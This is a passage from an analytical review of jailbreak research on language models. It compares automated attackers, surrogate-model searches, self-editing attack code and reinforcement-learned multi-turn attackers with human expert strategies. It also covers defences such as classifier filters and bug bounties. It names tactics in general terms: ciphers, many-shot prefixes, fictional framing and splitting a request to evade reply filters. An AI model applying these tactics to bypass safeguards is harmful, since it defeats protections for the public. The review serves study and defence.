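The two small models are surrogates that stand in for the target during the search. Each request takes 10,000 surrogate replies but at most 30 messages to the target. Sending so few messages to the target is useful because companies limit how many a user can send to a commercial model. But the method only works if prompts that work on the surrogates also work on the target. It also discards prompts that would have worked only on the target, so it is better at finding weaknesses that models share than weaknesses specific to a new model.

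### Results on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 99.5% of the requests against GPT-4o and 96.0% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using single messages in readable English. J2, which uses strategies written by experts, had reached 97.5% and 60.5%, or four fewer requests on GPT-4o and 71 fewer on Claude.

However, J2's figures come from earlier results by Kritz and colleagues, who used a different judge. The budgets also differed, since J2 could hold up to 90 conversations with the target about each request, while Jailbreak-Zero sent 30 messages after a long rehearsal on other models.

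Hu and colleagues ran an equal-budget test, but only against PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies from its own attempts. All three methods used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as the attacker.

| Method | GPT-4o, equal queries | Claude 3.5, equal queries | GPT-4o, equal tokens | Claude 3.5, equal tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak-Zero | 98.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% |
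| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91.0% | 37.5% | 86.5% | 37.0% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 22.0% |

The query limit applied to the attacker model, and Hu and colleagues don't mention counting the surrogates' replies. The researchers say both competitors rely on human strategies, but neither follows a plan written by an expert the way J2 does. The abstract of the published version calls Jailbreak-Zero the best automated method at a given compute budget, which is a broad claim to base on a comparison with two competitors.

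In another test, which better shows what the human advice contributed, Hu and colleagues kept their procedure but replaced their instructions with PAIR's. The success rate stayed at 99.5% on GPT-4o and rose from 96.0% to 96.5% on Claude, a difference of one request. PAIR's advice therefore made little difference, and Jailbreak-Zero's lead over PAIR probably comes from the sampling and filtering. Better human strategies might still improve the procedure, but success rates on these two models were already too high to show much gain.

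The choice of attacker model mattered much more. When the attacker was Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, the success rate fell to 82.0% on GPT-4o and 30.5% on Claude.

Jailbreak-Zero also reached 83% against RR, the defended Llama model that Scale AI's human experts had jailbroken on 51.7% of requests. The higher rate doesn't clearly show that the program outperformed the experts, because RR was also one of the two surrogates. The program chose which 30 prompts to use after trying all 1,000 on RR, and the same classifier scored both those trials and the final test.

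Newer commercial models were harder to jailbreak. Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 56.5% of requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash. It succeeded on 14.0% against GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 23.0% with low reasoning. With medium reasoning it scored zero, but OpenAI's service rejected most of the prompts with an error message before the model replied. Hu and colleagues suspect a separate filter, so the zero is weak evidence about the model itself. They did not test any hybrid against GPT-5.

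### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

A developer who wants to test a whole policy has no fixed list of requests, so the usual attack success rate doesn't apply. Hu and colleagues instead used three other measures when they tested 14 policies from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

Coverage is the share of policies for which more than a tenth of the attacker's prompts succeed. A prompt succeeds only if all five of the target's replies break the policy and the prompt isn't worded too much like an earlier success.

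Diversity is the average number of topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. A program estimates it by grouping prompts with similar embeddings.

Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, in this case a small model trained on real users' prompts:

fidelity = average over policies of (perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of attack prompts)

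A score of 1 means that the attacks are as predictable as ordinary prompts, and strings of gibberish would score close to 0.

These aims conflict. An attacker that keeps using its best trick will cover more policies but produce less variety. Hu and colleagues made the untrained attacker sound more like real users by mixing in word probabilities from the model trained on real prompts. At the stronger of two settings, this raised fidelity from 0.475 to 0.498 but lowered the average success rate per prompt from 21.1% to 12.6%.

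Fine-tuning worked better. Hu and colleagues used direct preference optimization on pairs of better and worse prompts. All five replies to each better prompt had broken the policy, compared with three or fewer for each worse one. To encourage variety, they removed near-duplicates from the better prompts. To raise fidelity, they added pairs in which both prompts had worked but one read more like a real user's. The target in the table is Llama 3.1 8B.

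| Training of the attacker | Coverage | Success per prompt | Diversity | Fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| For success | 92.9% | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| For success and fidelity | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| For success, diversity and fidelity | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone made the attacks less varied and less natural. The last version beats the untrained attacker on all four measures, and the improvement is large. Hu and colleagues call this Pareto optimality, meaning no measure can improve without another getting worse. But the experiment can't rule out a version that is better still on all four.

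After training on nine policies, the attacker's success rate also rose two- to fourfold on policies it had not trained on. This benefit shrank with more than 3,000 examples per policy, apparently because the attacker had overfit to tricks that worked on those nine. Retraining the attacker also helped when the target improved. Over two rounds of safety training for the target, the share of successful prompts fell from 48.4% to 39.4% for an attacker retrained after each round, and from 21.1% to 13.7% for the untrained attacker.

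The diversity score counts topics rather than tactics, so an attacker can score well by using one trick in many stories, as it can on WildTeaming's measure. The published examples include requests presented as research for a novel and as historical analysis, both familiar from human jailbreaks. A score of 321 is therefore weak evidence that the attacker produces new kinds of attack.

### Attacks taken from published research

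*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retains more human knowledge than the other systems because it gets many of its attacks from research papers. One agent searches for recent work on jailbreaking and scores each paper for novelty and reported success. It then writes code for the promising attacks and proposes combinations of ideas from different papers. An attack normally has to succeed on at least 30% of a small set of HarmBench requests to join the system's attack library. Another agent chooses which attacks to combine, using a record of what has worked before.

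Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 28% of HarmBench requests. The next best result was 14%, from templates by Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker. PAIR and TAP reached 4% and 5%, so fixed human templates did better than two automated methods that adapt to the target. Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer's 69% was below AutoDAN-Turbo's 76%, contrary to the claim in the results caption that AutoRedTeamer had a higher success rate on every model.

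AutoRedTeamer finds and programs attacks that human researchers devised and published, which saves an operator that work. It is useful for keeping a test suite up to date, but it depends on people continuing to publish new ideas.

### Libraries of skills that grow

*JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with 16 methods that its developers took from papers, software and websites. It stores each method as a "skill", a file of instructions on when and how to use it. The starting skills include role-play, translation, encoding and fictional settings.

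For each request, a planning model tries up to ten skills, starting with those that have worked best on similar requests. It chooses them with an upper confidence bound, the kind of rule that GPTFuzzer also adapts to pick templates. In a second stage, the planner looks for patterns in the failures, then revises a skill, combines several or writes a new one. It keeps a new skill if that skill works on at least one request where all earlier attempts had failed.

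On the AdvBench set of 520 harmful requests, JailbreakSkill's success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 13.9% after the first stage to 62.5% after the second. But the first rate was measured with ten attempts per request and the second with 30. PAIR's success rate rose from 29.4% to 45.2% with the same increase in attempts, so some of JailbreakSkill's gain probably comes from trying more often. On HarmBench, JailbreakSkill reached 41.0% against GPT-5.4, compared with 35.3% for the best competitor. TAP beat JailbreakSkill on AdvBench against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 78.1% to 51.4%.

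The first stage used at most ten of the 16 starting skills on each request, so some human methods were still untried when the new ones were used. This probably had little effect, because across all eight target models, the 16 skills together solved 72.6% of requests with one attempt each, while the ten-attempt stage solved about 70%.

The best evidence that the revisions produced something useful comes from a test on 55 requests from a separate benchmark. Two of the skills developed against GPT-5.4 succeeded on 38.2% and 49.1% of these requests with one attempt per request, so extra attempts can't explain the results. The skills also had no chance to adapt to the new requests.

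The skills may not be new ideas. One that Wen and colleagues call novel presents a request as an unfinished document for the target to complete, but the starting library already had skills for completing code and filling in tables. The planner seems to have improved an existing human tactic, which is useful to a tester but isn't evidence that it could have succeeded without that tactic.

### A program that rewrites its own attack code

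Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, let a coding agent change the whole attack program. AutoRISE starts with nine known techniques and a written list of ideas to explore, such as multi-turn attacks, mixed languages and impersonating someone in authority. The agent reads the results of the last run, forms a theory about why attacks failed, edits the code, and runs it for five minutes. It keeps the edit only if the score goes up:

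score = 0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (variety + novelty + categories covered + targets beaten)

The researchers tested how much the freedom to edit code matters by restricting the agent in two other runs. Late in the runs against GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also write new techniques in words, and 79% when it could change anything. All three runs began with the same nine techniques, so the comparison shows that a wider search helps but not how well the agent would do without the human starting point.

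A second experiment used GPT-5.4 and o4-mini as targets. The nine techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, and the agent eventually added two more. One teaches the target a cipher through examples, and the other puts a long series of harmless questions and answers before the harmful request. These two accounted for 97% of the successful attacks.

Gautam and colleagues then made a test set of 200 successful prompts and ran it three times. On average, 12.2% of the prompts worked on GPT-5.4, while no competing set exceeded 1.4%. The comparison favours AutoRISE because each of its 200 prompts had already worked at least once on GPT-5.4 or o4-mini, while the researchers sent the competing prompts unchanged. The 12.2% shows how often successful prompts succeed again, not the share of harmful requests that AutoRISE can jailbreak. GPT-5.2 is a better comparison because the agent had not practised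 on it. The rate on that model was 8.5%, and the best competing set again reached 1.4%.

The two techniques that Gautam and colleagues call "structural inventions" have precedents. Bijection learning, one of the older attacks in the J2 comparison, also teaches the target an invented code, and other researchers described many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which may well have learned about both from its training data. Choosing these techniques and getting them to work was still an achievement, since the nine starting techniques had almost completely failed.

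### Attackers that learn from reward

Auto-RT and TROJail train their attackers by reinforcement learning. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards the attacker based on how harmful the last reply in a conversation is. As in MTSA, a harmless early message can therefore be rewarded, but a single reward at the end gives little information about which messages helped.

They therefore added two rewards for the messages along the way. One is zero if a message triggers a refusal and otherwise equals the harmfulness of the reply. The other increases as the replies get closer in meaning to the harmful request, and counts for more later in the conversation. For turn *t* of *T*, it is

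reward = (*t* / *T*) × similarity between the reply and the original request

The researchers based these rewards partly on earlier multi-turn attacks. Together, the rewards encourage the attacker to avoid alarming the target and to keep moving towards the goal, as a human expert might advise. Crescendo follows much the same plan.

The attacker can also do well without this advice. Xiong and colleagues trained it with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without the two extra rewards, and it succeeded on 83.8% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that plans in words and has no such training, reached 77.0%.

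SEMA-Auto goes further by having the attacker produce its own starting material. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model, writes complete attack plans, which the researchers try on a target. They fine-tune the attacker on the resulting conversations, including the failures, and then use reinforcement learning to improve its messages and its decisions about when to stop. People still supply the harmful requests, the scoring system and the prompts with instructions for writing the first plans.

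The team trained a separate attacker against each of the most resistant targets. The table shows the success rates that *SEMA-Auto* reports for one conversation per request, with up to ten messages from the attacker.

| Target | SEMA-Auto, AdvBench | SEMA-Auto, HarmBench | Crescendo, HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-oss-120B | 68.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.9% | 53.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.5% | 66.0% | 14.5% |
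| GPT-6-Astra | 61.0% | 38.4% | 3.8% |

The HarmBench figures are more reliable than the AdvBench figures, because the attackers had trained on 80% of the AdvBench requests. The HarmBench success rate against GPT-5.4 rose to 91.8% with ten conversations per request instead of one.

These rates are high for recent models, but SEMA-Auto was trained on each target and Crescendo wasn't, so the comparison doesn't show that human strategies are obsolete. A fairer test would give the same training to an attacker that starts with Crescendo's plan. Training alone isn't always enough, either. TRACE, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded on only 3.8% of HarmBench requests against GPT-6-Astra after training on that model.

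### Whether human strategies are still needed

Hu and colleagues argue that hand-designed strategies may become less effective as safety policies change, and that a good attacker model can work without them. Their best evidence is that PAIR's instructions made no difference to the results. SEMA-Auto's high success rates also suggest that practice can replace a written plan.

The main objection is that these attackers aren't free of human ideas. People have been publishing jailbreaks since 2022, and the web text used to train a model probably includes many of them, along with research papers that explain why they work. An operator who leaves human strategies out of the prompt may still be relying on ones the model learned in training.

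Jailbreak-Zero's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Gemma 3 did far better than Vicuna as an attacker, and its training data could include two more years of published jailbreaks. But it is also a more capable model, and Panfilov and colleagues found that capability strongly affects an attacker's success. The familiar tactics in Gemma 3's prompts aren't proof either, because a model could think of an obvious excuse, such as claiming to be writing a novel, without having read a jailbreak.

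Panfilov and colleagues also observe that some human strategies don't arise naturally in automated pipelines. This is a stronger reason to keep experts involved, though a strategy may seem to be missing only because the search was too short. Suppose an attacker uses a strategy once in every 5,000 prompts on average. It has an 82% chance of never using it in 1,000 prompts, but only a 14% chance of never using it in 10,000. In Jailbreak-Zero, the strategy must also get past the surrogates.

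So a developer with a strong attacker model probably doesn't need human strategies to get a high success rate against GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The evidence that human strategies are unnecessary is much weaker for current models, and weaker still for finding every kind of weakness. J2's unaided stage can't show whether attackers need human strategies, because its attackers had general advice from experts.

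To address the practical dispute, researchers would need to run the three-way comparison that would isolate the effect of J2's expert strategies, but with strategies that no attacker model could have read. Experts would attack a new target, write down what worked and keep it private. The same attacker model would then start from the harmful request alone, an expert's strategy, or its own strategy, with the same budget and filter each time. People who did not know which starting point produced each attack would sort the successful ones by tactic.

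If the attacker found most of the experts' tactics by itself and jailbroke as many requests without their help, the experts would add little. If the experts' strategies repeatedly worked on requests that the other two versions never solved, human input would still be worth paying for. There should be enough prompts for rare tactics to show up, and the target should be hard enough that no version's success rate gets close to 100%.

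That experiment would not show whether the attacker's ideas originally came from people. To test that, researchers would need to train two attacker models on the same data, but with jailbreaks and papers about them removed for one model. Doing this with a model as large as Gemma 3 would be expensive, and removing every discussion of jailbreaking would be difficult, but a pair of smaller models could still be informative. If the filtered model wrote far fewer working prompts until it received some human tactics, Jailbreak-Zero would be better described as a hybrid that gets its human contribution through its training data.

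## Expert jailbreaks reused in developers' tests and defences

Developers can test every new model against each jailbreak that experts find, and use the jailbreak to train filters that block similar attacks. Expert jailbreaks remain useful in these ways even if automated attackers can find many jailbreaks without human strategies.

### From one report to a repeatable test

In ordinary software, a regression test repeats the steps that caused an old failure, to check after each change that the fault hasn't come back. Suppose the bookshop pays outside testers for jailbreaks, and one of them sends in her messages about the reading group. The staff repeat the messages and confirm that the assistant names the murderer. Then they turn the messages into a template, fill it with 500 other titles, and count how often the assistant gives away the ending.

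After retraining the assistant, the developers send the 500 messages again. They also test it with novels that weren't in the training data, to see whether it has learned to resist the trick or only memorised the titles. Finally, they send questions from real reading groups to check that it still helps people who aren't attacking it.

Anthropic collects jailbreaks through an ongoing bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults. According to its February 2026 Risk Report, approved hackers get free access to a model and try to make it answer eight harmful questions about biology, and a program grades the answers. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and less for one that works on only some of the questions. An average of more than 100 hackers a month have taken part since May 2025.

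Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that works reliably whatever the request. It is much easier to convert into a test than a jailbreak that depends on the wording of a single question. Multi-turn attacks are harder to convert, because a retrained model's replies may no longer fit the recorded messages.

Checking a jailbreak report takes more than reading the reply. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had hackers test an early version of Anthropic's filters. They graded replies against a checklist of facts taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but a software fault had kept sending text after the filter flagged the reply. Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some reworded the question until it was nearly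 harmless, while others produced replies long enough to match the checklist through volume alone. A regression test built from those reports would mostly measure the grader's weaknesses.

Anthropic's response to a confirmed jailbreak depends on how widely people know about it, how well it works, what a fix would cost, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. Judging how well a jailbreak works includes checking whether it impairs the model's reasoning.

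### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still be of little use, because disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured it with 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Fifteen of the jailbreaks came from the bug bounty, five from expert red-teamers at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and eight from published work.

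Each jailbreak is a fixed template, often combined with a code, so no language model has to write anything. Zhu and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. Because these questions have known answers, a program could score the replies without judging how harmful they were.

They also tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to reason first, and kept the best score for each jailbreak. With five models, one of them at two settings, this makes up to 8,400 combinations, far more than a group of experts could test by hand. They calculated the tax as

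relative loss = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

so a model that drops from 60% to 40% has lost 20 percentage points, or a third of its accuracy.

When jailbroken, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark score (20.4 percentage points). Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% (7.1 points) with maximum thinking. At that setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

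One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding disguised text. In a sample of transcripts from three models, accuracy correlated closely with success at decoding, and Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Opus 4.6 had both greater ability and extra thinking time, so the comparison between the two extremes does not separate their effects.

The tax was higher on questions that require reasoning. Averaged across the models, the loss was 21.8% on the benchmark where reasoning helped most and 12.0% where it helped least. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks. In a preliminary test on a task the model had to carry out by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. The tax might therefore be much higher for someone who wants a model to run a long project than for someone who asks it for facts.

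These results weaken an argument that has reassured developers. In its February report, Anthropic took some comfort from limited tests in which many jailbreaks reduced the model's ability, "often very significantly". Three months later, Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, advised developers not to rely on this when arguing that a model is safe.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current filters, so their average accuracy loss isn't a direct measure of danger. Some of the more complicated codes often got past the filters, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. One automated attack got past the filters on at least 92% of a small set of harmful requests, and reduced the strongest configuration's accuracy by only about 2%. The study covers only Claude models, and assumes that jailbreaks reduce accuracy on harmful questions as much as on harmless ones.

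### Training a filter on variants of one example

A developer who has seen a new jailbreak only once has very little to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could provide more examples by writing variants. They used six published attack strategies, including PAIR and Crescendo. For each strategy, the model read an observed jailbreak, summarised how it worked, and wrote a similar attack for a different harmful request. It made 1,000 attempts per strategy.

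Peng and colleagues used the variants in five defences. The simplest was a list of text patterns to block. The most successful was a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2, a filter that reads each prompt before the target model does. They fine-tuned it on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and ordinary harmless prompts. The target models were GPT-4o and two small open models.

They tested the filter on new attacks that used the same six strategies and on altered versions of those strategies. One altered version, for example, was the same multi-turn attack with its messages in code. Given one example per strategy, the fine-tuned filter reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. If half of the attacks had worked before, about 0.2% of the familiar ones and 3.2% of the altered ones would still work. The list of text patterns also did well on familiar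 attacks but much worse on altered ones, as one would expect of a defence that matches particular wording.

Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the researchers trained the filter on repeated copies of the original examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two test sets. With 1,000 attempts to write variants per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

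After fine-tuning, the filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts. Part of the reason may be that the harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, one of the collections of public conversations that supplied WildTeaming's tactics. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have adapted to that collection. The increase could be larger for users whose questions differ from those in WildChat.

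Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can detect a successful jailbreak after the model has replied, even if they can't detect it in time to stop the reply. This may be difficult in practice. Anthropic had planned to look for jailbreaks by checking conversations afterwards, but it said in its February report that it was giving this work less priority because it hadn't proved useful enough. The company now relies more on its bounty and on contractors who search the internet, including criminal forums, for jailbreaks.

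A delay of a few days may be acceptable if an attacker needs weeks of help from the model, but not if a single reply could cause serious harm. Attackers could also try to corrupt the process by feeding it misleading examples. *Rapid Poison* (2026), a paper listed by Pulse Augur, presents such attacks.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic builds its filters from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which it calls a constitution. A language model uses this list to write harmful and harmless requests, along with replies to them. Software then translates them, rewords them and applies known jailbreaking techniques. Separately, a model without refusal training uses descriptions of known techniques to write new attacks, some of them multi-turn. This is the same kind of hybrid as J2 or GOAT, but it is used to produce training data for a defence.

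Sharma and colleagues chose filters partly because training the target model on successful attacks had worked poorly in their early experiments. For example, the model did not reliably apply what it learned from attacks in ordinary text to code. Their system has one filter that reads the user's prompt and another that checks the reply as the model writes it, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway through.

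They recruited hackers to try to make a prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could plausibly be as low as 3,242. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, though nine went past six questions.

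The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, which added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 extra refusals in their sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so people with legitimate reasons to ask about chemicals are wrongly refused more often.

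In this study, the researchers tested the practical version with 5,681 automated attempts rather than human hackers. They made the attempts from techniques and text changes that they had left out of training. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and some were designed to beat filters. Fewer than 5% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without filters. This is good evidence that the filters work beyond their training examples, but the thousands of hours of human testing were done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

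The team also replayed a sample of the hackers' prompts against several versions of the defence. These prompts succeeded 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% with both filters from the prototype. But a model with no safety training gave a harmful reply to only 16% of the prompts, probably because many hackers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them. A replayed attack may fail because it was a poor attack, so developers need to run it on an unprotected model too.

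### Expert findings that changed the design

More attacks on these filters revealed a weakness that extra training examples might not have fixed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who scattered a request across a long text, or had the model answer in terms that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. The filter for replies wasn't given the prompt, so it could miss the second kind of attack. The researchers therefore replaced the two filters with one that checks the prompt and the reply together.

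This filter needed more compute, so its developers added a lighter stage in front of it. The final version uses a probe, a small program that reads the target model's internal activity and adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter.

Cunningham and colleagues had hackers try to make each version answer eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The amount of computation is shown relative to the earlier filters.

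| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses less compute, but it is less certain that it is more robust. At the separate filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The target models also differed, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. The final system refused one request in 2,000, which is well below the 0.38-percentage-point increase reported in 2025 but slightly more often than the two versions before it.

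The project also turned human attacks into a reusable test. Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers and used them to compare filters without paying for a new round of red-teaming each time. They included only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used for training. This is stricter than setting aside exchanges at random, because one person's attacks often resemble each other, and a filter trained on some of them would have an advantage on the rest.

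### How developers combine human and automated testing

According to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, developers now add filters to their models, search for failures with their own red teams, pay outside researchers through bug bounties, and give government institutes in Britain and the United States access for testing.

Anthropic's 2026 documents follow this pattern. The company runs a dedicated bounty before deploying a significant change to its biology filters. In its June system card, the document that accompanies a new model, it reports internal and external red-teaming of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. For prompt injection, it uses external red-teaming, tests against attackers who adapt to the defence, and a live bug bounty. Another 2026 system card lists both the Anthropic bounty and an external benchmark for agents that use tools.

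OpenAI also offers a bounty for universal jailbreaks, which researchers can join by invitation or application. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, quotes the company's announcement.

Automation may take over more of this work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming". It had built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran between April and September, using the same eight questions and three generations of filters. Sharing these meets two of the conditions for a fair comparison between people and software.

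A filter that works in tests may still be switched off on some platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. A complete regression test would therefore send known attacks through every route people can use to reach the model.

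### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

As with template searches, even a very large set of variants may represent only a few ideas. Suppose a filter blocks all six strategies in a test, and imagine that these six are a random sample of all the strategies an attacker could use. If a share *s* of all strategies still works, the chance that none of the six does is

(1 − *s*)⁶

This equals 5% when *s* is about 39%. The developer therefore can't rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than a third of all strategies still work. Writing 1,000 variants of each of the six strategies provides much better evidence about those six, but doesn't change this calculation. With 28 strategies, *s* would be about 10%.

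The calculation understates the problem because known strategies are the ones developers have had a chance to train against, not a random sample. Attackers don't choose strategies at random either, but keep looking until one works.

The altered attacks in *Rapid Response* don't solve this problem, because Peng and colleagues trained the filter on examples of all six underlying strategies. A harder test would be to train the filter on five strategies and attack it with the sixth, repeating this for each strategy. WildJailbreak's protection was also weaker against templates that people had written independently.

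Knowing the general idea of an attack also doesn't guarantee protection against new versions of it. Sharma and colleagues had trained the prompt filter to block attempts to set up a coded conversation, but attackers later got past the filters by disguising the model's replies. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that one team found a universal jailbreak that passed all eight levels of a public challenge in February 2025.

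New human testing helps, but whether it finds a jailbreak still depends on who takes part. In Cunningham and colleagues' bounty, participants made 569,000 attempts on the version with a small and a larger filter, and none found a jailbreak that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, with considerable effort and the help of automated tools.

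## Human, automated and mixed attempts in open competitions

The outside experts who broke Anthropic's filters had automated tools, but there were too few successes to tell how much the tools contributed. Open competitions provide far more data, because hundreds of people attack the same targets and the organisers log every attempt. But entrants choose their own methods, so a method may look effective only because stronger or more persistent entrants prefer it.

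### The Crucible study

Crucible is a free website where people attack AI systems as a game. It belongs to Dreadnode, the security company whose testing agent attacked Llama Scout. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts that 1,674 users made on 30 Crucible challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

In many of the challenges, as in the bookshop example, a model is given a secret, called a flag, and told not to reveal it. In harder challenges, the user has to get a model to open a hidden database table or run a forbidden command. These tasks mostly don't involve harmful requests, so the results apply to jailbreaks only indirectly. But software can check whether a flag is correct, so the results don't depend on a fallible judge. Many of the targets ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model in 2024.

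Only 2.0% of attempts worked, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. One user made 37,698 attempts, almost 18% of the total.

To compare methods, Mulla and colleagues split each user's attempts on a challenge into sessions, starting a new session after any gap of more than five minutes. They then classified 19,823 sessions in three stages. First, they labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated, and sessions with ten requests or fewer as manual. Next, a program trained on these labels scored the less obvious sessions, relying most on the number of requests. Finally, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o reviewed the sessions that seemed likely to be automated, and a session counted as automated if either model classified it as automated.

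The researchers acknowledge that this procedure probably labels some manual sessions as automated. The reported counts also don't quite fit the rule that one vote is enough to label a session automated. GPT-4o alone flagged 881 sessions, so the final count should be at least 881, but it is 868.

The success rates are for user-challenge pairs, each covering everything one user did on one challenge. A pair is "hybrid" if it includes both a manual and an automated session. The label doesn't mean that the person guided the software, or that either session used anything from the other.

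| Approach | Pairs | Solved | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual only | 6,280 | 2,992 | 47.6% |
| Automated only | 160 | 123 | 76.9% |
| Hybrid | 187 | 118 | 63.1% |

(The manual counts come from adding up the paper's figures for each challenge.) The paper's headline success rate for automation, 69.5%, combines the last two rows:

(160 × 76.9% + 187 × 63.1%) / 347 = 69.5%

In the headline figure, anyone who used automation at least once therefore counts as automated, even if they found the solution by hand. The abstract also says that 5.2% of users used automation, but 347 is 5.2% of the pairs, not the users.

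### Why the hybrid rate is misleading

People usually stop once they have solved a challenge, so those who try a second method are mostly those whose first method failed. This may explain why automation appears in the table to work better without a person.

Suppose 100 people run a script against the same challenge and 60 of them solve it. The other 40 then try by hand, and 20 succeed. Under Mulla and colleagues' definitions, the first 60 would be in the automated-only group, with a success rate of 100%, and the other 40 would be in the hybrid group, with a success rate of 50%. Yet the manual work raised the number of solvers from 60 to 80. The same thing happens when people start by hand, because those who succeed quickly never try a script and so never enter the hybrid group.

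The five-minute rule makes this worse. A careful user might type a few messages to see how the target behaves, spend an hour writing a script, and then run it. That user counts as hybrid, although the manual session was only preparation.

Hybrid users may also have faced harder challenges. Mulla and colleagues found that people had more reason to automate when a challenge was hard to solve manually, but they don't report the hybrid rate for each challenge. Difficulty does not seem to explain the larger gap between automated and manual users. Based on the paper's figures for each challenge, manual users would have solved about 48% if they had faced the same mix of challenges as users who automated, which is almost exactly the share they did solve.

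Differences between the users are a more likely explanation. Someone who writes a script for a puzzle probably has more skill and patience than someone who leaves after a few messages. The manual group includes all the casual visitors, and 41.1% of users never solved anything. Crucible supplies sample code for automating attempts, but users still have to want to use it.

Automated sessions also contained 472.5 attempts on average, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, that difference alone would raise a session's chance of success from 0.8% to 38%. In one of the paper's examples, an automated session found a flag on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Persistence is an advantage of software, but it doesn't show that the software's individual attempts were better than people's. The classification also relied heavily on the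 number of requests, so a very persistent person could be classified as automated.

Finally, people contributed ideas to the "automated only" attacks too, because a user had to choose an approach and write or adapt the script. Many of these attacks were therefore hybrid pipelines, and the gap between 76.9% and 63.1% is almost no evidence of whether adding human knowledge to an automated attack helps or hurts.

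### Solving times

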